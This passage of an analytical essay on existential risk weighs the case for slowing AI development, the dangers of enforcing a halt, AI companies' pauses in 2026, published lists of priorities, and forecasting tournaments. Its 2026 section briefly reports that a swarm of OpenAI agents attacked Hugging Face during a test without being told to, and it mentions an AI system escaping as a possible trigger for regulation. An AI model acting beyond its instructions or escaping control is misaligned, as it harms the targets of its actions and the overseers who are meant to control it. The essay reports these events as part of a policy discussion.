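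The argument supports slowing down but not stopping. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would presumably catch up within 7 to 14 months. Amodei's "year or two" could therefore use up the lead, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. Todd sees some hope for one, since China also worries about the risks and a country that is behind has more to gain from a slower race. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies are closest to the Americans in programming, the ability that matters most for automating AI research, and seem to have copied most in that area.

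### Computing power and a sudden jump

If companies stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up. McAleese lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. If the supply of computing power doubled every year, for example, a company that resumed after a two-year halt could use four times as much as before. It might skip the intermediate models that researchers would have used to learn what was going wrong, which would raise a′.

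The strength of this objection depends on what governments restrict. A ban only on large training runs creates the problem, while a limit on chip production prevents much of it. Governments could also raise a cap in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. Waiting periods largely avoid the problem because companies keep building models and only delay using them to build the next ones. The risk of an overhang is a good reason to plan the end of a halt before it starts, but it does not show that slower development is more dangerous.

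### The benefits that delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, any delay will lead to deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year, so delaying advanced AI by a year could mean at most about 60 million more deaths, even if AI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average, counting only people now alive. Under these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is much lower if future generations count or if AI would prevent only some deaths. A delay of many years that hardly lowered the risk would be very hard to defend.

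Cures lost to delay are not an existential catastrophe, so they affect whether delay is worthwhile but not whether it lowers existential risk. A permanent halt, however, might itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

### Preventing extinction by risking tyranny

Enforcing a worldwide halt would require great power. Bostrom set out the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls have been useful, but one day people might draw a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, perhaps because it lets any small group kill millions. Bostrom argues that surviving such an invention could require close surveillance of everybody and a world authority that could make states comply, though he recognises that a despot could use the same powers.

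A halt could therefore lower extinction risk and still raise existential risk. Suppose it cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 4%, and let t be the added chance that its enforcement leads to a lasting tyranny. Leaving out the background risk, the halt lowers total risk if

(1 − 0.04) × (1 − t) > 1 − 0.10

so t must be below 6.25%. This treats tyranny and extinction as equally bad, and people who think one of them much worse would set a different limit.

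A halt could at first be enforced without watching everybody, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, the kind of conspicuous equipment that Sandberg found easier to restrict. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a halt that lasted for decades would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, which would mean watching more and more people. A halt of a few years, with an end date and inspections run by several countries, carries much less of this danger. Even then, a government that could switch off chips remotely might use that power against its opponents.

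Unrestrained development could also end in tyranny. Todd warns that AI could let one company or government watch every person around the clock and command a robotic army loyal to a single leader. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. However, a race with a large enough prize may leave one winner. Because tyranny is a risk with or without enforcement, t has to measure only the risk that enforcement adds. That added risk is probably small for a short slowdown, but it could cancel the whole benefit of an indefinite worldwide halt, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

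### What companies and governments did in 2026

In early 2026, companies were becoming less willing to promise to stop development. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being told to. In a September essay, Amodei gave this attack and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Employees of frontier AI companies also supported "pacing the frontier" in an open letter. But Elon Musk, of xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead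 withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model limits misuse by customers, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

Donald Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of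 AI governance (Alberto).

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic followed with a delay in November. Leading companies are therefore willing to stop some work for weeks while competitors carry on and no law requires it. Anthropic's decision is better evidence of willingness to stop as a precaution, because it said no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before its pause. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its initial public offering.

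Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while a competitor was catching up. The pauses also don't show how much the risk fell, because nobody can observe a or a′, and converting weeks of delay into percentage points of risk requires a guess like McAleese's.

OpenAI has also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, but it is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but does not limit what either country builds.

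In November Amodei called for a federal law requiring evaluators, testing and waiting periods. States could still set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it is helping to write rules that protect a market leader from smaller competitors. UA.News reports that they gained a new example to cite in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine which companies a bill would burden, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still reduce risk.

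Congress is divided, and in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) says he thinks significant legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Todd also thinks a sudden event, such as an AI system escaping, might change governments' minds. They may then have to agree on a slowdown within weeks, and they could verify it only if engineers and diplomats had already worked out how. Todd therefore recommends doing that work now. It requires few resources and commits nobody to a halt, so people who disagree about whether to slow AI down can still support it, as long as the inspection tools would be of little use to a dictator.

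## Published lists of recommended actions and how they have held up

Todd's advice to work out now how governments could verify a slowdown comes from one of many lists of priorities. Researchers have published such lists for more than a decade. Later events show whether anyone followed the advice in the older lists and, less often, whether the reasoning behind it was right.

### Bostrom's signposts

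In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Bostrom (2014) suggested looking for "signposts", meaning things the world could have more or less of, such as faster computers. A useful signpost has to be "visible from afar", so that people can easily tell whether a project contributes to it, and there must be strong reasons to believe that more of it would be good, or bad. "Maximise expected value" doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't help anyone judge a particular project. The number of people in the lecture room does meet it, but nobody knows whether a fuller room is better for the world.

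Bostrom asked only about the sign of each item, leaving aside how much anyone could change it, and called the answers "very tentative".

| Signpost | Verdict in 2014 | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower | Faster computers bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding |
| Research on controlling AI | Faster | Already a priority for Bostrom's institute |
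| Lead of the first team to build advanced AI | Many years | The team could slow down at the end to add safety measures |
| Synthetic biology | Slower | "We haven't thought as carefully about that" |
| International peace and cooperation | More | "Looks good" |
| Effective altruism | Faster growth | "Robustly good" |
| Preventing smaller catastrophes | Probably more | A small disaster might lead to better safeguards against a large one |
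| Economic growth | Unclear | People who had thought hard about it disagreed |

Developments in computer hardware went against Bostrom's wishes. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months during the deep learning boom, much faster than before 2010. The leading American companies are now only months apart. The world did not follow the verdicts, but that doesn't show they were wrong.

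The testable part of the reasoning about hardware has held up fairly well. Developers have made much of their progress with bigger models and longer training, and they often don't know what a model has learned. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that developers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When the developers moved the coin, the model still headed for the right-hand end.

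The verdict on synthetic biology was too broad to be much use. The field has contributed both to rapid vaccines and to the first steps towards mirror bacteria. Broad categories are easy to identify far in advance, but they are more likely to include both work that reduces risk and work that increases it.

### The growth of effective altruism

Effective altruism brought a great deal of money to work on existential risk. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general by December 2021. Not all of the AI grants were for work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy also funded some of the early investigation of mirror bacteria, which led to one of the most promising actions in the field.

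In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's most famous donor, launched a large fund for projects to improve the long-term future. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and the fund closed. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The collapse affected work on existential risk because projects lost their funding and the movement's reputation suffered. In 2023 Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* suggested that some new training programmes in AI policy should be separate from the effective altruism "brand".

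The more troubling charge is that warnings about AI helped start the race to build it. In his talk, Bostrom praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for its work on controlling AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had warned for years that AI could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in advanced AI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic.

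One defence is that cheaper computing would have led to these systems anyway, perhaps in companies that cared less about safety. If the warnings brought advanced AI forward by two years, then at McAleese's rate of 1 percentage point a year they added about 2 percentage points of risk. To have reduced risk overall, the movement would need to have cut it by more than that through research, recruits and safer practices. Nobody knows how long the companies would have taken to appear without the warnings. The movement may well have done more good than harm, but "robustly good" was too strong a description.

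### Whether peace is obviously good

Bostrom's audience laughed when he said that peace looked good, presumably because it seemed too obvious to need saying. In the discussion that Rose began five years later, Alex Lintz's case against peace depended on the claim that major wars reduce inequality. In Lintz's account, governments that conscript millions of people feel they must compensate them afterwards, and bombing destroys the property of the rich. Future wars might need fewer soldiers and destroy less property, so this could be the last period in which a war would reduce inequality. If inequality then kept rising, it might lock in bad values or cause unrest.

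Pablo Stafforini thought Lintz's point about the origins of the United Nations was worth highlighting because Bostrom considers global governance important, and added that the League of Nations followed the First World War. Ben Harack recommended the political scientist John Ikenberry's book on how victors rebuild international order. Neither tried to refute the argument. Lintz himself came closest, by saying that peace was still probably good.

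The League of Nations failed to prevent another world war, and the war that led to the United Nations also produced nuclear weapons. Governments can also cooperate without a war. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cites the recovery of the ozone layer, the founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. But such cooperation can be slow. Experts had recognised a serious risk from climate change in the 1950s, decades before the panel was founded.

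Suppose, as a rough estimate, that existential risk this century is 1 in 6 and that a war between great powers carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. The institutions that followed the war would have to cut the remaining risk from 16.7% to below 15.8% to make up for it. If the war carried a 5% chance, they would have to cut the remaining risk by more than a quarter, to about 12.3%. The war would also kill a great many people for an uncertain benefit, so Lintz's conclusion seems right.

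Peace is a poor signpost for a different reason. Almost everyone wants it, but governments disagree about whether disarmament or stronger arsenals would achieve it, so the goal of peace is often not enough to judge whether a particular policy is good.

### How people compiled the later lists

The Global Priorities Project, which worked with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom was director, was unusually open about its method. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the work. The team gathered 107 ideas from its own discussions and from workshops with other researchers, then removed any that were too vague or of no use to diplomats. Each member scored the rest separately on difficulty, value and existing resources. The top 15 went forward, along with two that represented neglected categories. After further study and advice from more than 50 researchers and policymakers, three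 remained:

- rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight;
- international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics;
- more international attention to existential risk.

The team considered how two of these could backfire. Discussing rules for reflecting sunlight could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and a powerless official for future generations might let other departments stop thinking about the future. The team also warned that campaigners would find it very difficult to "take back" publicity. It did not name any way pandemic exercises could raise the risk, although an exercise about an engineered disease may give somebody harmful ideas.

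All three proposals had some follow-up. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative held an exercise about an engineered plague at the Munich Security Conference. That year Switzerland also asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of geoengineering, but withdrew the request when other countries objected. Cremer and Kemp note that a major report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk. The team had said at the outset that all its proposals for building attention might succeed and still "lead to no tangible results".

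Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* cover every major risk. They include renewing New START, strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, screening DNA orders and researching how to align AI with human values. Ord argued for them one risk at a time and did not score them against each other. He also discussed some ways such actions could backfire, including the misuse of asteroid deflection. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, but only until February 2026. Screening has advanced, though the American rules still don't cover private buyers.

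Buhl and Kraprayoon (2023) wrote the Rethink Priorities list of twenty projects, whose top five included better information security at leading AI laboratories. Three researchers scored about 300 ideas, four-fifths of them from outside the team, spending roughly two minutes on each. They then asked experts for comments and spent about half an hour on each of the best 30. The process took about 100 hours. The team thought there was a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of study, which implies that it would drop about eight of the twenty.

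Many entries come with warnings. For example, another group trying to coordinate AI companies could make agreement harder, and engineers who help safety researchers might speed up AI development. The team also left some particularly risky ideas off the public list, so readers cannot see how it weighed their risks.

Snodin, who led the team, described the results in December 2023. After narrowing its focus to AI, the team had seriously considered 19 ideas and looked for founders for four. A programme to prepare students for careers in American AI policy was about to start, and the team was running another project itself. The work had taken about two and a half years of staff time. The team then stopped looking for outside founders by default, partly because funding was scarcer than expected and strong founders were hard to find. Snodin also doubted the scoring system, because the team had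 understood too little about each project when scoring it, and the results had hardly differed from its first intuitions.

Shulman and Thornley use a different test: whether a measure is worth its cost to people alive today. They start from estimates by Ord of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

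1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Measures that reduce it include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories, all of which were in the Biden administration's 2023 budget.

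If such measures cut that 1% by a tenth, they would save about 330,000 American lives on average, worth $3.3 trillion if the government values preventing a death at $10 million. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate, the same proportional cut is worth $330 billion. The measures could therefore be justified even if the risk estimates are far off, but the size of the cut is also a forecast, and a cost-benefit analysis accounts for backfires only if someone quantifies them.

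The newest of these lists comes from outside the effective altruism movement. It is in *How to save the world*, a 2025 European Leadership Network handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues. The handbook begins with targets that governments have already accepted, such as those in the Paris Agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. It then proposes ways to get governments to act, from campaigns to new institutions and legal incentives. It also maps how dangers affect each other. For instance, countries that adopt nuclear power might use it to hide weapons programmes.

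Nobody has measured how much any item on these lists changed existential risk. The available evidence is treaties, exercises and new organisations, which show only that somebody acted. Rethink Priorities recognised part of this problem, and one of its twenty projects was an independent team to check whether past grants had worked.

### What repetition across lists is worth

Research on controlling AI appears in the lists by Bostrom, Ord and Rethink Priorities. Defences against pandemics appear in all the later lists. Most lists also recommend recruiting people or raising awareness, which the people who write such lists already do.

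This agreement is less impressive because many of the writers knew each other's work or worked together. The Global Priorities Project thanked Ord and Shulman for their comments. Shulman and Thornley rely on Ord's estimates. Snodin, who now uses the surname Bruckamp, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Even Max Daniel, who disputed many of the answers to Rose, helped review ideas for Rethink Priorities.

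An item can also sound more certain as people pass it on. Stafforini, who had transcribed Bostrom's talk, answered Rose by listing peace, AI control and the growth of effective altruism as actions that appear to be "robustly" good at reducing existential risk. Stafforini mentioned that Bostrom was tentative, but Bostrom had used the word "robustly" only for effective altruism.

Suppose an action that lowers risk has a 60% chance of appearing on any given list, and one that doesn't has a 30% chance. Each independent appearance then doubles the odds that the action lowers risk. If the odds start even, five independent appearances raise the probability to 97%. If four of the five lists copied the first, the probability is only 67%. Real lists fall somewhere between full independence and outright copying.

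Agreement with people from other backgrounds should therefore count for more. Kinninmont and colleagues, like Ord, include nuclear arms control and biological weapons. However, they emphasize climate change much more than Rethink Priorities does, whose researchers assumed that AI accounts for most existential risk. The Global Priorities Project had said that a group with a different perspective might produce a different list.

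### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer and Kemp think the field's recommendations reflect an unusual set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines hopes for technologically enhanced people, the view that a larger total of well-being is always better, and a priority for the distant future over the present. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured judging actions only by their consequences, and total utilitarians must be an even smaller group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the main organisation for human enhancement, 90% were men. A few very rich donors pay for much of the research, and some also sit on advisory boards.

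Cremer and Kemp argue that these values affect what gets recommended. Ord considers AI the greatest danger but recommends research on aligning it instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. *Future Proof*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience report that Ord co-wrote, gave British policymakers the same advice. Cremer and Kemp also note that the same field readily supports halting dangerous research in biology. They suspect that AI gets gentler treatment because it is central to the future that many researchers in the field want.

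Cremer and Kemp reject the reply that scholars only make suggestions and elected governments decide. They say scholars in this field seek influence and have gained it, as when Boris Johnson referred to Ord while prime minister. A better reply is that unrepresentative people can still be right, which Cremer and Kemp accept. They also expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding, whatever they think of space settlement.

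Shulman and Thornley partly answer the criticism. They agree that governments could not impose extreme costs on living people for tiny gains in long-term safety, because voters would reject it. Their case would hold even if future generations did not matter, so it can justify many of the same measures without the values that Cremer and Kemp dispute. They don't answer the complaint about shared estimates, because their main figures still come from Ord.

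Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and more public deliberation about its proposals. Deliberation suits questions of value, such as how much surveillance people would accept to prevent an attack. It is less likely to settle whether a particular experiment would help an attacker, which takes specialist knowledge. After the Rethink Priorities project, Snodin wanted to rely more on the views of leading AI risk researchers, because their knowledge seemed to outweigh the danger of groupthink. That might well improve individual choices but would also make the next list less independent of the previous ones.

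The complaint about AI applies less now than in 2021. Rethink Priorities' top five in 2023 included agreements between AI companies, possibly on how fast to scale up their models. By 2026, even the heads of some of those companies were calling for slower development.

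## How far experts agree and how accurate their estimates are

Most recommendations in these lists depend on estimates of how large a danger is and how much an action would reduce it. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that forecasters in this field wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and that short-run events are poor guides to long-run outcomes. Researchers can still measure how far well-informed people agree and how accurately the same people forecast questions that resolve soon.

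### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the surveys on nuclear policy and biological safeguards, held a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

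Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. It could not do this for questions about 2050 or 2100, so it also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those whose predictions came closest. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

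A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a lasting tyranny or a permanent collapse with millions of survivors, so the extinction figures leave out part of existential risk. The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that danger, except in the last row, which gives the median across fields.

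| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Some of the expert groups were small. About 30 specialists answered the questions on AI, 13 answered those on nuclear weapons, and only 7 gave final answers on pathogens.

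Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. For engineered pathogens, their estimates differed by a factor of about four for catastrophe and a hundred for extinction.

These gaps matter even when people agree on what share of a risk an action would remove. Suppose both groups accept that screening DNA orders would cut the extinction risk from engineered pathogens by a fifth. Screening then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points on the experts' figures and by 0.002 points on the superforecasters'.

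Dividing the table's extinction risk by its catastrophe risk also gives a rough estimate of q, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe becomes an existential one. It is about 7% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. But these figures apply to wars that kill at least 800 million people, and the 2024 nuclear survey counted any that killed at least 10 million. On the superforecasters' figures, about two-thirds of the catastrophes counted in the survey would have to reach 800 million deaths for the crisis communications network to lower existential risk as much as eliminating the danger from asteroids and comets would. On the experts' figures, one in sixty would be enough.

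### Why debate changed so few minds

The gap hardly narrowed over four months of argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, since the right answer would not be known soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation. Their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

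The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart. The superforecasters' median fell to about a tenth of its starting value, while the experts' rose slightly. The institute had kept this question out of the debates because it feared participants would write down dangerous ideas, and asked it only in surveys before and after. Half of the 14 biology experts did not answer the second survey, so their median may have risen only because of who dropped out.

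Some participants blamed the format. One commented under the institute's announcement that written threads were probably inadequate for such complex subjects. Another recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their own reasoning.

People's estimates also seem to reflect a general outlook. Those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too, although the evidence about these dangers has little in common. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by wording, but offered this only as a personal view.

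The historical record alone is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Most forecasters put the past rate of such catastrophes at zero, while others started from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in n years very likely has an annual probability below 3/n. For 77 years the limit is about 3.9% a year, and at that limit a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely.

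### Disagreement about AI

Part of the disagreement about AI concerns when advanced systems will arrive. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply by 2070. Hadshar and the institute report that, under this assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the gap has a cause other than timing.

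In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Drawing on an interview with Ezra Karger, who worked on the research, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone with that view has little reason to slow AI down this decade, but may still want governments to build institutions that could control it later.

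Near-term events may not settle the disagreement over AI risk. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same developments over the next few years, neither will have a reason to change its view when those developments happen.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given an 8.6% probability that this would happen by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability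 of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

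The superforecasters' errors about AI weaken one of the reasons for their low estimates of AI risk, since they raised those estimates more than fourfold when they assumed advanced AI by 2070. But a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it would kill everyone. In the institute's data, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any long-term risk, so we cannot use it to judge whose estimates to trust.

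Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The study gives some reason to trust specialists over decades when the subject changes slowly and has a history to learn from, but a first existential catastrophe would have no such history.

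### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

All these questions are about what will happen. To judge an action, people also have to estimate how much difference it makes, and forecasts of that kind are seldom tested against results. Some were tested in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the necessary materials and minimal instructions to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

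In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the uplift results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
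| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

Superforecasters predicted how many novices would succeed much more accurately than virologists did, but they were hardly better at predicting the effect of the language models. In relative terms they were further off, because they expected the models to double the success rate, whereas virologists expected them to raise it by a third. Forecasters can therefore know how common an outcome is and still misjudge what would change it. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but the ranking of their forecasts seems robust. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers at random, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

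The trial was also small. If the two groups were almost equal in size, the percentages mean that five people succeeded without language models and four with them. By a rough calculation, these numbers cannot rule out a benefit of about 6 percentage points, which would have nearly doubled the success rate. But a benefit of 15 points, which the median forecaster expected, is very unlikely.

The result also affects estimates of how much safeguards on language models reduce biological risk, because those estimates have to start from how much the models help. If the models gave novices almost no help with these tasks in mid-2025, safeguards could barely have reduced the risk from novices doing this kind of work. The trial provides little evidence about experts, and models have improved since. Forecasters expected 7% of the novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026,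 and 11% in 2030.

No experiment has tested how much greater laboratory skill would raise the chance of an epidemic, so estimates still rely on judgment. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a later trial in which language models made success five times as likely, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Even so, estimates of outbreak risk moved noticeably closer together after people saw the trial's results. Of the 65 who then answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen each other's forecasts, which may account for some of the convergence. But tournament participants had seen each other's forecasts too, and had debated them, and their estimates hardly converged, so the new evidence probably helped.

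### Agreement about what to do

People can agree about where to put resources while disagreeing about the size of a risk. Tournament participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts against different dangers. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Perhaps the superforecasters thought work on AI risk was short of money. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything yet, they ended up giving slightly more to work on nuclear risk than to work on AI risk.

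Experts can agree even more strongly on particular practices. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. For several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits, 98% agreed at least somewhat.

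People who agree that companies should test their models may disagree about whether testing removes half the risk or a thousandth of it. They may support testing because it is cheap, or because they think a responsible company should do it whatever the effect. In the 2024 nuclear survey, no expert expected a communications network to raise the risk, but even the middle half of their estimates of its benefit differed by a factor of more than 200. When 98% of experts vote in favour of an action, their estimates of its benefit could differ just as widely.

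A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not fill this gap. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts rated how severe various AI risks are, who is vulnerable and who should take responsibility, but were not asked which measures work or how hard each risk is to reduce. The paper acknowledges that this matters for policy, since a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for limits on deployment or a halt to development, while a moderate one might have an easy fix. The typical expert rated the expected harm as "substantial", but the panel disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes are.

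### How the choice of respondents shapes a consensus

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Experts who are willing to debate existential risk for months may also differ from colleagues who decline.

Suppose 30% of a field is worried about catastrophe, and 90% of the worried and 50% of everyone else support some safety practice. Then 62% of the whole field supports it. But if worried people make up 80% of those who answer a survey, the survey will show 82% support, even if everyone answers honestly.

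Surveying only people who know the subject well does not remove the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek the arguments out while others look at them briefly, find them weak and go back to their own work. Either way, a survey limited to people who know AI safety well would report more concern, so that result alone is not evidence that the concern is justified. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by reporting each group's answers separately, as the tournament did, and by finding out how people who declined would have answered.

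### Why the top of a ranking is probably too high

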